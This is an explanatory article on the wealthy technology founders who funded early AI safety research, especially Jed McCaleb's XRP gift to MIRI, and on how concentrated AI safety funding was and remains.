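# Technology founders as early patrons of AI safety research, and their influence on the field

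## What AI safety research was in its first fifteen years, and who paid for it

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. It includes policy work and technical work such as alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. AI companies, governments and large foundations now pay for this research, but they paid for almost none of it between 2000 and about 2015. The field then consisted of a few small organisations, funded largely by gifts from people who had made money in software, online payments and, towards the end of that period, cryptocurrency. These donors were patrons, meaning they paid for the research from their own fortunes, either directly or through a foundation or fund.

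### The worry, and why the usual funders stayed away

The worry behind AI safety research starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. If engineers built a machine good enough at engineering to improve its own design, the improved machine would be better at finding further improvements, and after enough rounds it would far exceed human intelligence. Good named this the "intelligence explosion". Later writers called it "the Singularity", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

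The danger is that a machine able to plan and invent better than anyone will tend to get what it aims at, even where people would object. Its skill does not determine what its goals are, and it could do harm without hating anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to turn Good's argument into a research programme, wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that such a mind might be benevolent, malevolent or merely uncaring. He called the benevolent kind "Friendly AI" and wanted to work out in advance how to build it. No machine of the time came close to this level of ability, so the research consisted mostly of essays, design sketches and some mathematics.

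Two of the most specific explanations for why universities, public agencies, companies and big foundations left AI safety research alone come from a fundraiser and a donor. In November 2002, just after losing the funding for his own post, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list of supporters. In that message, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) said that most big foundations defined their interests too narrowly for a project like his, worked in funding cycles that would bring no money for many months, and relied on committees whose members feared looking foolish to each other. He thought small foundations were more promising if a founder could decide quickly and alone, without having to justify the choice to anyone. He considered individuals the most likely source of money.

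Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, explained his approach as a donor in a September 2007 interview that Reason printed as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He looked for causes that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for. He said that a horizon of 20 to 40 years was too long for a company, and that governments and universities held back because the work was too unconventional or fitted no political agenda.

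Both men had reason to like this explanation, since it implied no fault in the work. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* argued that AI researchers ignored him because his method was "vague to the point of uselessness", and that academia had no general problem with radical ideas. One hostile comment is weak evidence, but the essay partly supports it. Yudkowsky complained there that audiences and fellow researchers wanted to see code, and that anyone who admitted they weren't ready to write any immediately lost standing. By then he had concluded that he wasn't ready. A reviewer at a public agency would have found no system to test and few results to check, which is a fairly ordinary reason to turn down an application. Both explanations are probably true.

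### Four organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. They supported his research fellowship with $24,000 a year and rent-free living space on property they owned. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

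The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the dangers of AI. The University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'* credits the Oxford Martin School with setting it up. The money came from one man, James Martin, whom Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes as an IT entrepreneur. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small portion of it started Bostrom's institute, according to *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. The institute closed in April 2024.

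Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and the centre studies several besides AI. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. According to CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* page, Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service, and of the file-sharing program Kazaa.

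Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark has led since it began in Massachusetts in 2014. It mostly organises, campaigns and gives out grants. In January 2015 it held a meeting of researchers in Puerto Rico, which the institute says helped launch the AI safety research programme that Elon Musk backed.

Tallinn, then, co-founded two of these four organisations, and he gave money to the other two as well.

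### From speeding AI up to making it safe

The oldest of the four began as an effort to build superintelligence, not as a safety organisation. In January 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a scheme to use open-source software to spark an AI industry, with 2010 as the target date for the Singularity. That September a member of a mailing list asked whether the new institute meant to study the Singularity or to promote a belief in it. Yudkowsky replied that it meant to do neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence." The exchange survives in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (Atkins 2000), a message that Brian Atkins, the first patron, signed as a director of the institute, so he knew what he was funding.

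In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explained why he had been in a hurry in 1997 to build a superintelligence. He had reasoned roughly that if life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so that possibility could be ignored. If life does have a meaning, people have argued about it for so long without agreeing that the problem is probably too hard for them, and a superintelligence should solve it. Building one was therefore either right or no more wrong than anything else. He also wanted to move quickly because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology might arrive first. He later concluded that his argument about meaning had rested on a hidden, mistaken assumption that any mind that worked out what it "should" do would be bound to do it.

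The documents suggest that the institute turned towards the dangers of AI gradually, and that it began to do so before its move to California in 2005, the date histories often give. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky's announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed Friendly AI among its subjects and gave its long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity. Safety was then a design problem to solve on the way. The break came in late 2002. By Yudkowsky's account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at his old proposals and concluded that they would have been fatal if anyone had managed to carry them out, and that he had to stop. MIRI's own history puts the change between 2000 and 2003.

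The institute's official wording changed more slowly. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on its tax forms up to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it was to develop a "safe, stable, and self-modifying" one, so the stated goal was still to build an AI. Only the 2013 version emphasised making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect, whoever creates it, and it still kept the option of building such a system "as necessary". The year 2005 is a tolerable midpoint for the organisation's shift, but about three years too late for its founder's.

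The patrons seem to have had little to do with any of this. The Atkinses stopped paying in November 2002, in the same season that Yudkowsky changed his mind, but Brian Atkins attributed the decision solely to personal finances and said that their view of the institute had not changed. Both of them stayed on its board. Thiel told Reason in 2007 that free countries should be "pushing the accelerator further and harder" on technologies such as AI, because otherwise worse people would develop them, though he granted that the dangers were real. His position was closer to the institute's founding plan than to what Yudkowsky believed by then, but Thiel was funding the institute anyway.

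### The patrons

The table runs in order of first known gift to AI safety work. The last row falls just outside the fifteen years.

| Patron | Source of wealth | First known gift | First recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Internet business | 2000, founding money and a research fellowship | Singularity Institute |
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, an early stake in Facebook, a hedge fund | December 2005, matching offer | Singularity Institute |
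| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | December 2010, matching offer with Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute |
| Jed McCaleb | Cryptocurrency | 2014, cryptocurrency gift | MIRI |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | January 2015, money for a research programme | Future of Life Institute |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | 2015, contribution to the same programme, through Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute |
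| Vitalik Buterin | The cryptocurrency network Ethereum | 2017, cryptocurrency gift | MIRI |

Some entries are less certain than they look. *Singularity Institute* (2011), the source for the Atkinses' wealth, is a copy of an old encyclopedia article that calls them Internet entrepreneurs and gives no further detail. Tallinn may have given something before December 2010, since the announcement of the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* already describes him as a donor, though a more recent one than Evans. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that mainly directs Moskovitz and Tuna's money (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), soon began funding MIRI as well. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, lists Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI starting in August 2016.

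### The forms support took

A recipient may spend an unrestricted gift as it chooses, but must spend a restricted grant on a stated project or purpose. This difference affected Yudkowsky's salary. He was both a director of the Singularity Institute and its research fellow, and to avoid the appearance of directors paying themselves from general funds, the institute made a rule, not required by law, that he could be paid only from money a donor had expressly released to the fellowship. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outside supporter's reading of the institute's tax forms, found that the forms for 2002 to 2005 reflect this rule, listing his pay as research grants with a note that no public funds went into them. Unrestricted gifts in those years therefore supported the institute but not its main researcher.

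In a matching offer, the patron promises to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give, up to a ceiling. The Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) asked major donors to provide matching funds for a $10,000 drive for the fellowship. Thiel's offer, less than two years later, had a ceiling of $100,000, and Tallinn and Evans's had a ceiling of $125,000. Matching appeals to small donors because each dollar they give seems to bring in a second one. If the patron would have given the full sum anyway, their gifts bring in no extra money from the patron, though the offer may still draw in people who would otherwise have given nothing.

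A cryptocurrency gift is a donation of digital coins instead of cash. In the United States, donors can usually give coins that have risen in value to a charity without paying tax on the gain. The charity then has to decide whether to sell the coins immediately or hold them, and they may be worth far more or far less a year later.

Patrons also took advisory and board positions. Thiel joined the Singularity Institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006, six days before his matching offer closed. An adviser lends a name and gives opinions when asked, but has no vote. The Atkinses had seats on the governing board, whose members share legal responsibility for the organisation and vote on its budget and leadership.

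Buying shares in an AI company differs from donating because the investor may profit if the company succeeds. A shareholder can also learn about a laboratory's work from the inside, and sometimes influence it, in ways that no charitable gift would provide. Tallinn and Musk were both early investors in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Fortune (2020) traces Tallinn's fear of superhuman AI to that investment. This is doubtful because DeepMind only started in 2010, and by that December Tallinn was already matching gifts to the Singularity Institute.

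Through these arrangements a patron can supply money, reputation, advice, and a way of choosing which projects to pay for, though not always all four. The Atkinses gave money and helped run the institute, but they were not well known. Thiel brought a name that journalists recognised. Musk's 2015 gift was meant for many researchers, and the Future of Life Institute chose them.

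## Jed McCaleb's support, from a cryptocurrency gift to his own AI laboratory

Jed McCaleb supported AI safety research in more ways than most patrons. He gave MIRI cryptocurrency, became one of its advisers, donated to an AI laboratory and helped a grant-making fund choose projects. By 2026 he was running his own laboratory.

McCaleb is a programmer from Arkansas who left the University of California, Berkeley, without a degree. In 2000 he released eDonkey2000, a file-sharing program whose network had over four million simultaneous users at its peak. In 2006 his company agreed to stop distributing it and pay the American record industry $30 million. He then turned Mt. Gox, a site he had planned for trading Magic: The Gathering cards, into an exchange where people could buy bitcoin with dollars. He sold it in 2011, three years before it collapsed. His next project was Ripple, a payments network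 with its own currency, XRP. He left his main role there in July 2013 and co-founded a similar network, Stellar, the next year.

### The XRP gift

In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, decided the institute should accept XRP donations as well as bitcoin, and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP himself. Muehlhauser hadn't known that McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*.

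The gift became public in January 2014, but MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts it as income for 2013. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser valued the coins at $525,000 at the time of the donation. At that value, the gift was nearly a third of what MIRI raised in the year to February 2014 and the largest single donation it had ever received.

The gift also left MIRI with more XRP than it thought made sense in a diversified portfolio. In *Want to help MIRI by investing in XRP?*, posted on 18 January, MIRI (2014) invited supporters to buy some from it, both to reduce this holding and to increase the number of people using Ripple. The post included a blogger's favourable explanation of the currency and a link for opening a Ripple wallet.

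Helping Ripple grow was not part of MIRI's mission, but it benefited McCaleb, who was still a director of Ripple Labs, the company behind the currency. CoinDesk reported that the company planned to distribute 55% of all XRP and keep the rest, hoping that its value would rise as the network became popular. MIRI openly named McCaleb as Ripple's creator, and nothing suggests that he asked for the promotion. But holding half a million dollars in XRP gave MIRI the same interest in the price as McCaleb had, which a cash gift would not have done.

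Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that MIRI would convert some of the coins into dollars and bitcoin, sell some to fans and keep "a significant chunk" as an investment. By 27 March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of them for roughly $227,000. It probably sold the rest by the end of the year. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of MIRI's 2014 tax return, shows the institute's "other securities" falling from $512,105 in January to $13,996 in December. The January figure is so close to the value of the gift that it very likely represents the gift. McCaleb gave about $105,000 more in XRP during 2014, and MIRI sold that as well.

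MIRI's later cryptocurrency sales seem to have gone worse than its early ones. Excluding cryptocurrency, MIRI counted about $97,000 in gains and interest for 2014, but its tax return shows a net investment loss of $117,755. The most likely explanation is that MIRI sold coins for less than their book value.

### What the coins would be worth now

MIRI published the value of the coins but apparently not their number, which can be estimated in two ways. XRP traded at about $0.02 when CoinDesk reported the gift. If that was also the price on the day McCaleb gave it, the $525,000 gift was about 26 million coins. But the price rose sharply soon after the donation, and by March MIRI had sold a quarter of the coins at prices that would value the whole gift at about $908,000. If those sales averaged $0.02 a coin, McCaleb gave about 45 million. The second estimate fits the evidence better because CoinDesk's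 price dates from after the rise.

The table applies later prices to both estimates. The 2017 price comes from U.Today's *XRP Price Prediction 2026* and the other two from finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

| Date | Price of one XRP | Value of 26 million | Value of 45 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, before that year's boom | $0.006 | $160,000 | $270,000 |
| 4 January 2018, the peak | $3.84 | $100 million | $173 million |
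| 4 December 2026 | just under $1 | $26 million | $45 million |

MIRI spent about $6.5 million in 2024, so at the December 2026 price the coins would cover four to seven years of spending at that rate.

Selling the coins was a reasonable decision, even though a boom followed. They made up more than a quarter of MIRI's assets at the end of 2013. Had MIRI kept them, the gift would have lost half its value or more by early 2017, and MIRI had no way of knowing that the price would then soar. It also had an immediate use for the money. At the start of 2014 MIRI had one full-time technical researcher, and by March 2015 it had four. Muehlhauser wrote that McCaleb's donation let the research programme "jump forward" sooner than he had planned. Directors tend to be generous when they thank donors, but MIRI did make the hires. Money from a sale in 2018 would have come too late to hire Nate Soares,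 who was one of two researchers to join in April 2014 and was executive director by October 2015.

McCaleb was also much better able than MIRI to bear the risk of holding cryptocurrency. He could keep his own through the bad years and give away the proceeds later, whereas a small charity has salaries to pay. He kept a great deal of it, and Forbes put his fortune at about $3.9 billion in 2026. Most of the gain from the boom therefore stayed with him, and he remained free to spend it on something other than MIRI.

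MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor later gave the institute 3,001 MKR, a token that carries voting rights in a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend up to $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025. This arrangement was tidier than the earlier one because it gave the donor a say over timing without tying MIRI's budget to the price of a token.

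### His role as an adviser

MIRI described McCaleb as "an advisor to MIRI" in December 2015, in a note under a guest article he wrote for its winter fundraiser. He probably took on the role after his first gift. In early 2014, CoinDesk named several members of MIRI's advisory board, including Thiel and Bostrom but not McCaleb, though its list may have been incomplete. MIRI's 2014 tax return does not list him on the governing board.

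McCaleb's only recorded advice is the conversation about accepting XRP. Muehlhauser had already decided to accept the currency by then, so the main result was the donation. There is no known record of McCaleb's advice changing a decision about MIRI's research, hiring or spending. He may well have given informal advice in private, which often leaves no record, but his title alone is poor evidence that he had any influence.

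*Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters* (McCaleb, 2015), a guest article, explains why he gave. He expected human-level AI much sooner than most people did, and thought its effects would be transformational for better or worse. He wanted people to be able to check the decisions and goals of AI systems as these became more capable. He also valued MIRI's nonprofit status, because he thought research free of any duty to make a profit would be "safer and more neutral". He did not discuss whether depending on a few large donors might create other pressures.

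### The $773,137 on MIRI's list

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, credits McCaleb with $773,137. His two XRP gifts, valued at the time he gave them, account for about $630,000 of this, leaving about $143,000.

A grant to another organisation may explain more than half of the gap. In the first half of 2021, McCaleb agreed to give $82,000 to AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and MIRI was to receive the money on the group's behalf. MIRI lists McCaleb as a "recent" donor, meaning he gave at least $500 in the past five years, which fits a payment in mid-2021. If MIRI did count this grant, about $61,000 remains. That could be smaller gifts or matching funds, which MIRI credits to the donor whose gift attracted them.

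An earlier version of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, from when the institute had about 400 fewer contributors, listed the same total for McCaleb. Most of his support for MIRI therefore came in 2013 and 2014.

### OpenAI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced McCaleb as a new donor in February 2018. Two years later he began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses an "S-process" in which several recommenders estimate the value of each additional dollar to each applicant. The fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists him as both a funder and a recommender for that round.

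McCaleb gave much less than the fund's main donor, Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists seven grants from McCaleb totaling $243,000, including the one to AI Impacts, and about $9.5 million from Tallinn. A little over half of McCaleb's money in that round went to groups that study AI or existential risk. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists only one grant from him, $250,000 for a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

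### A laboratory of his own

In 2020 McCaleb founded the Astera Institute, a nonprofit, with his spouse Seemay Chou, a former biology professor. In their first five years they tried various ways of funding and carrying out research. In February 2026 they announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) that they would concentrate on intelligence and the life sciences, and would separate Astera's grant-making foundation from its technical divisions. Chou became president of the foundation, and McCaleb chief executive of the divisions for neuroscience and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform tasks as well as people can.

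Two days later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the next decade to building AGI on principles taken from the brain. That is roughly 1,300 times the total on MIRI's list. George, who was to lead the effort, came from Google DeepMind. He had earlier co-founded Numenta and Vicarious, two companies that took ideas for AI from the brain. At Vicarious he became known for software that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text websites use to block automated programs. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026.

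Doris Tsao, who studies how brain activity produces perception, leads the separate neuroscience programme. McCaleb has pledged $600 million to it on top of the $1 billion, according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article. The programme's scientists plan to fit mice with tiny brain implants and record their neural activity during simple tasks such as navigating a maze. They want to match patterns of activity to particular perceptions and actions, first in mice and later in monkeys and people. George's team would turn the findings into software, and the software would suggest further experiments.

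McCaleb's move from funding safety research to building AI had some continuity with his earlier interests. He told Forbes that he had wanted to work on AI all along and that cryptocurrency had been "in some sense, a big detour." His reasons for funding Astera's work also resemble his reasons for funding MIRI. He praised MIRI in 2015 for not needing to make a profit, and George told Forbes that start-ups lose time preparing demonstrations for their next investors.

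McCaleb's own role did change, though. MIRI could decide for itself what to do with the cryptocurrency he gave it, but at Astera he is both the funder and the chief executive, so a researcher who concluded that the project was dangerous would have to persuade him.

### Whether brain-like AI would be safer

Astera's case for its approach begins with the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other leading AI models. McCaleb argued that companies have put so much into scaling up this design that they may miss better ones. He listed abilities he thought it lacked, such as long-range planning and learning continuously from experience, although this criticism became somewhat weaker as models took on much longer tasks during 2026. He also argued that nobody knows how to keep such a system's goals aligned with human values in situations unlike its training, or can reliably explain its decisions.

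He expects a system that works more like a brain to be easier for people to understand and to think more like them. George hopes for designs that are more transparent and easier to control. This is plausible, but people understand each other mostly from long experience of human behaviour, and hardly at all from knowledge of neurons. A program that learned the way a brain does might still behave in unfamiliar ways. Much about how the brain works is also still unknown, as the $600 million Astera plans to spend on studying it suggests.

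The objection to the project is that a new way to build AGI adds to the danger even if its developers mean well. Researchers would have a second kind of system to make safe, and the methods they have developed for transformers might not work on it. Astera hopes for AI that learns from far fewer examples, which could make AGI cheap enough for more people to build. It also plans to publish its research openly because it believes the whole field should share progress on AGI. It would then have no control over who used the results or how carefully they used them.

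McCaleb justifies his spending by calling brain-inspired AI "underexplored". If he is right, a billion dollars will probably speed up its development considerably. Astera could then argue less convincingly that someone will explore alternatives to today's dominant approach anyway. That argument does have some support, since Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, recently raised $1 billion for a laboratory that also looks beyond the dominant approach.

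Astera has itself supported safety research. It made Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, a research fellow to work on the safety of brain-like AGI. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes proposed that about 96% of the human brain is devoted to large-scale learning algorithms, and that brain-like AGI could arrive within decades. He considered giving it prosocial motives, so that it cares about others, an unsolved problem. A machine could learn and plan as well as the brain does but lack whatever makes most people care about each other.

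The research questions McCaleb set out for George's team in February 2026 are about ability: how an agent adapts to a changing environment, how it works out which of its actions earned a rare reward, and how it organises memory. He did tell Forbes that motivation is one of the things transformers lack. If Astera learns how the brain acquires skills before anyone learns how it produces concern for other people, its work could make AI more capable without making it easier to align.

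## How much the patrons gave, and how concentrated it was

Funding concentration is the share of income that an organisation or field gets from its largest sources. It was high in AI safety when the Singularity Institute operated on about half a million dollars a year, and it remains high now that donors give the field hundreds of millions.

### Thiel's share around 2010

In February 2011, staff of the Singularity Institute told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it had brought in an estimated $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Thiel therefore supplied between 36% and 50% of its income.

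A staff member later added that the institute had taken in $631,794 in 2009 and would report more for 2010, which would put Thiel's share below 40%. But the institute's income included revenue from its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which earned little more than it cost, so Thiel's share of donations alone was higher.

The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, including about $226,000 on salaries for its four full-time employees. Thiel's gift would have covered those salaries. Without it, the institute would have fallen short by between $50,000 and $250,000.

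Thiel's foundation gave $1,627,000 in all, according to MIRI. This is only about 4% of the money on MIRI's list of named donors, but the institute once depended on him far more than that share suggests. Similarly, McCaleb's gifts come to 2% of the listed money, but his XRP made up nearly a third of one year's fundraising.

### MIRI's largest donors

By April 2026, about 180 donors had each given MIRI at least $5,000 and agreed to let it publish their names. Together they gave $39.85 million. Open Philanthropy gave $15.9 million of this, Buterin $5.4 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $3.4 million, and Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation $1.6 million each.

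Some of these donors drew on the same fortune. Tallinn is the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and his own gifts and the fund's total $5.0 million. His contribution may be lower than that, because the fund has also distributed money from McCaleb and others. It may also be higher, because the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI another $1.1 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that Tallinn's donations paid for the initiative's grants to organisations. If all of this money was his, he gave about $6.1 million and ranks ahead of Buterin.

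| Method of counting | Largest source | Largest three | Largest five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By name on the list | 40% | 62% | 70% |
| By fortune | 40% | 66% | 72% |
| By fortune, including anonymous donors | 25–27% | 59–64% | 75–76% |

In the count by fortune, Open Philanthropy's gifts count as Moskovitz and Tuna's, and Tallinn's total is $5.0 million. Thiel and McCaleb complete the top five. If the Berkeley charity's gifts were also counted as Tallinn's, the top three's share would rise to 69% and the top five's to 75%.

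Some of the largest donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are anonymous. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes three separate Ethereum investors who each gave at least $500,000: one in 2017, one in 2018 and 2021, and one in 2026. It doesn't give their exact amounts, but it lists the named donors in exact order of their published totals, which makes it possible to estimate what the anonymous donors gave.

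The investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 is listed first on the page, above Open Philanthropy, so they probably gave at least $15.9 million. This fits the $15.6 million that MIRI got for the MKR tokens it received in 2021. The 2026 donor is listed between Buterin and Tallinn, which suggests a gift of $1.6 million to $5.4 million. The 2017 donor probably gave $1.1 million to $1.6 million. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because the page leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose total should put it near the top.

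If these figures are roughly right, the three investors bring the total to between $58 million and $63 million, assuming the largest of them gave the minimum consistent with its rank. No single donor then accounts for much more than a quarter of the money, but the top two gave about half and the top five about three-quarters. MIRI's biggest patron is probably anonymous, so nobody outside MIRI can look into whether that donor's investments conflict with its work, as anyone can for Thiel or Moskovitz.

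The list's totals also include matching funds, so the percentages include some money that came from somebody else. The list omits thousands of small donors, since MIRI counts 4,872 contributors in all. If those donors gave an average of $500 each, including them would add about $2.4 million and lower the top five's share by about three percentage points.

MIRI's main source of new money has also changed. Buterin's and Thiel's totals are the same on MIRI's November 2021 and 2026 lists, and Open Philanthropy's grew by only $1.2 million. Tallinn's own total grew by $546,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is missing from the 2021 list, appears on the 2026 list with $3.4 million. Unless the fund gave much of that before November 2021, Tallinn's money in this period, including the fund's, came to more than three times Open Philanthropy's.

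### What MIRI lived on from 2023 to 2025

MIRI's audited accounts are more useful than lifetime totals for seeing how much was given in any one year, although they don't name donors. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2025), and those for 2025 come from its *Independent Auditors' Report* of July 2026.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Investment income | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
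| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million | $7.1 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $1.4 million | $2.1 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |
| 2025 | $2.3 million | $1.8 million | $4.6 million | $7.7 million | $12.4 million |

Over these three years MIRI spent $21.2 million and received $4.1 million in new gifts and grants, less than it earned from its investments. In 2024 new gifts and grants covered 9% of its spending, and more than half of that money came with restrictions on its use.

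In 2024 MIRI was living on old gifts, and very largely on one of them, although its income alone suggested that it hardly needed patrons. At the end of 2023 it held $8,585,297 that donors had not yet allowed it to spend. A year later this had fallen by exactly $2.5 million, the yearly amount that the donor of the MKR tokens had allowed it to spend. By the end of 2025 no money remained under that restriction.

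Such savings make an organisation more independent for a while. MIRI could spend $6.5 million in 2024 without persuading anybody to give it more than $600,000. But its assets at the end of 2025 would cover only about 19 months of spending at that year's rate, so it would soon have needed another large gift. It received a gift from the third Ethereum investor in 2026.

MIRI also began to earn some money of its own. In 2025 it took in $378,000 from book sales and royalties and $244,000 from sharing its office. Together these made up about 14% of its income but would have covered only a month of its expenses.

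### When the money rises and falls with a market

MIRI itself held less than $200,000 worth of cryptocurrency at the end of 2025. Its exposure to cryptocurrency prices comes mostly through its donors.

Tallinn made this link explicit in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, which committed him to a minimum amount of giving each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was the value of 20,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, at its lowest price that year. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so he had to give at least $42 million. Tallinn (2025) reported that he gave $51 million to the final recipients and spent another $2.0 million on administration and software for philanthropy.

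Under this formula, every $100 change in the lowest price changed the minimum by $2 million. Using the lowest price was cautious, because a brief crash would reduce what he owed for the whole year even if ether recovered within days. It also made the pledge nearly useless for budgeting, since nobody could be certain of the minimum until the year ended.

In practice Tallinn's giving seems to have been steadier than the formula implied. Ether lost about two-thirds of its value during 2022, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants fell by only 7% that year, from $19.4 million to $18.1 million, according to the totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Grants then rose to $42.3 million in 2023 and fell to $24.0 million in 2024. In every round from 2019 to 2024, the fund paid out at least as much as it had estimated in advance, and in several it paid out far more.

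These totals measure Tallinn's giving imperfectly, because they include some money from other funders and because probably less than half of what he gave in 2024 went through the rounds. Still, they suggest that a rich enough patron can protect recipients from a bad year in the market. That protection ends if the whole fortune is lost, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

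A market boom greatly increased the value of Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute. The creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him an enormous number of tokens without his asking. He gave a large share of them to the institute, which valued the gift at about $665 million on its tax return, nearly 17 times the combined gifts of all MIRI's named donors. The institute probably raised less cash than this, because selling that many tokens tends to push the price down. Even a fraction of the sum would have made it one of the richest organisations in the field.

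The next big source of money may be shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, discussed this with Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. One estimate puts the new charitable wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI at $370 billion if both companies go public. If the donors spent a tenth of it each year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year across all causes.

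TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that this would tie the budget for checking AI to the value of AI companies. If their shares fell, money for independent scrutiny would shrink just as the need for it grew. This is likely if a financial panic lowers share prices while the technology keeps improving, but if they fell because progress had stalled, the need would probably fall too. AI shares suit the cause better than ether in that respect, because their value should tend to rise as AI becomes more powerful.

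### The whole field in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

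The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for grant seekers, also covers other funders. The table below shows its estimates alongside Coefficient's own figures and the latest results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351–400 million | $1 billion | Its own count of commitments; the bulletin's higher 2025 figure adds up public grants |
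| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | A staff member's statement for 2025; twice the growth in its published total by June for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million or more | Results of its grant rounds, for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A forum profile for 2025; a job advertisement for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
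| Smaller funders | Under $30 million | About $60 million | Mostly announcements and rough guesses |

These figures put philanthropic funding at roughly $500 million to $550 million in 2025. Coefficient supplied about 70% of it, a larger share than Thiel's at the Singularity Institute in 2010. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to about 55% in 2026, mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Longview's forecast is especially uncertain because it assumes that one exceptional half-year will be repeated. Longview mostly advises other donors on where to give, so its total combines several donors' money.

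The totals count some money twice because funders sometimes give to each other. Coefficient's figures are commitments, some of which will take years to spend. For example, its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, covers three years.

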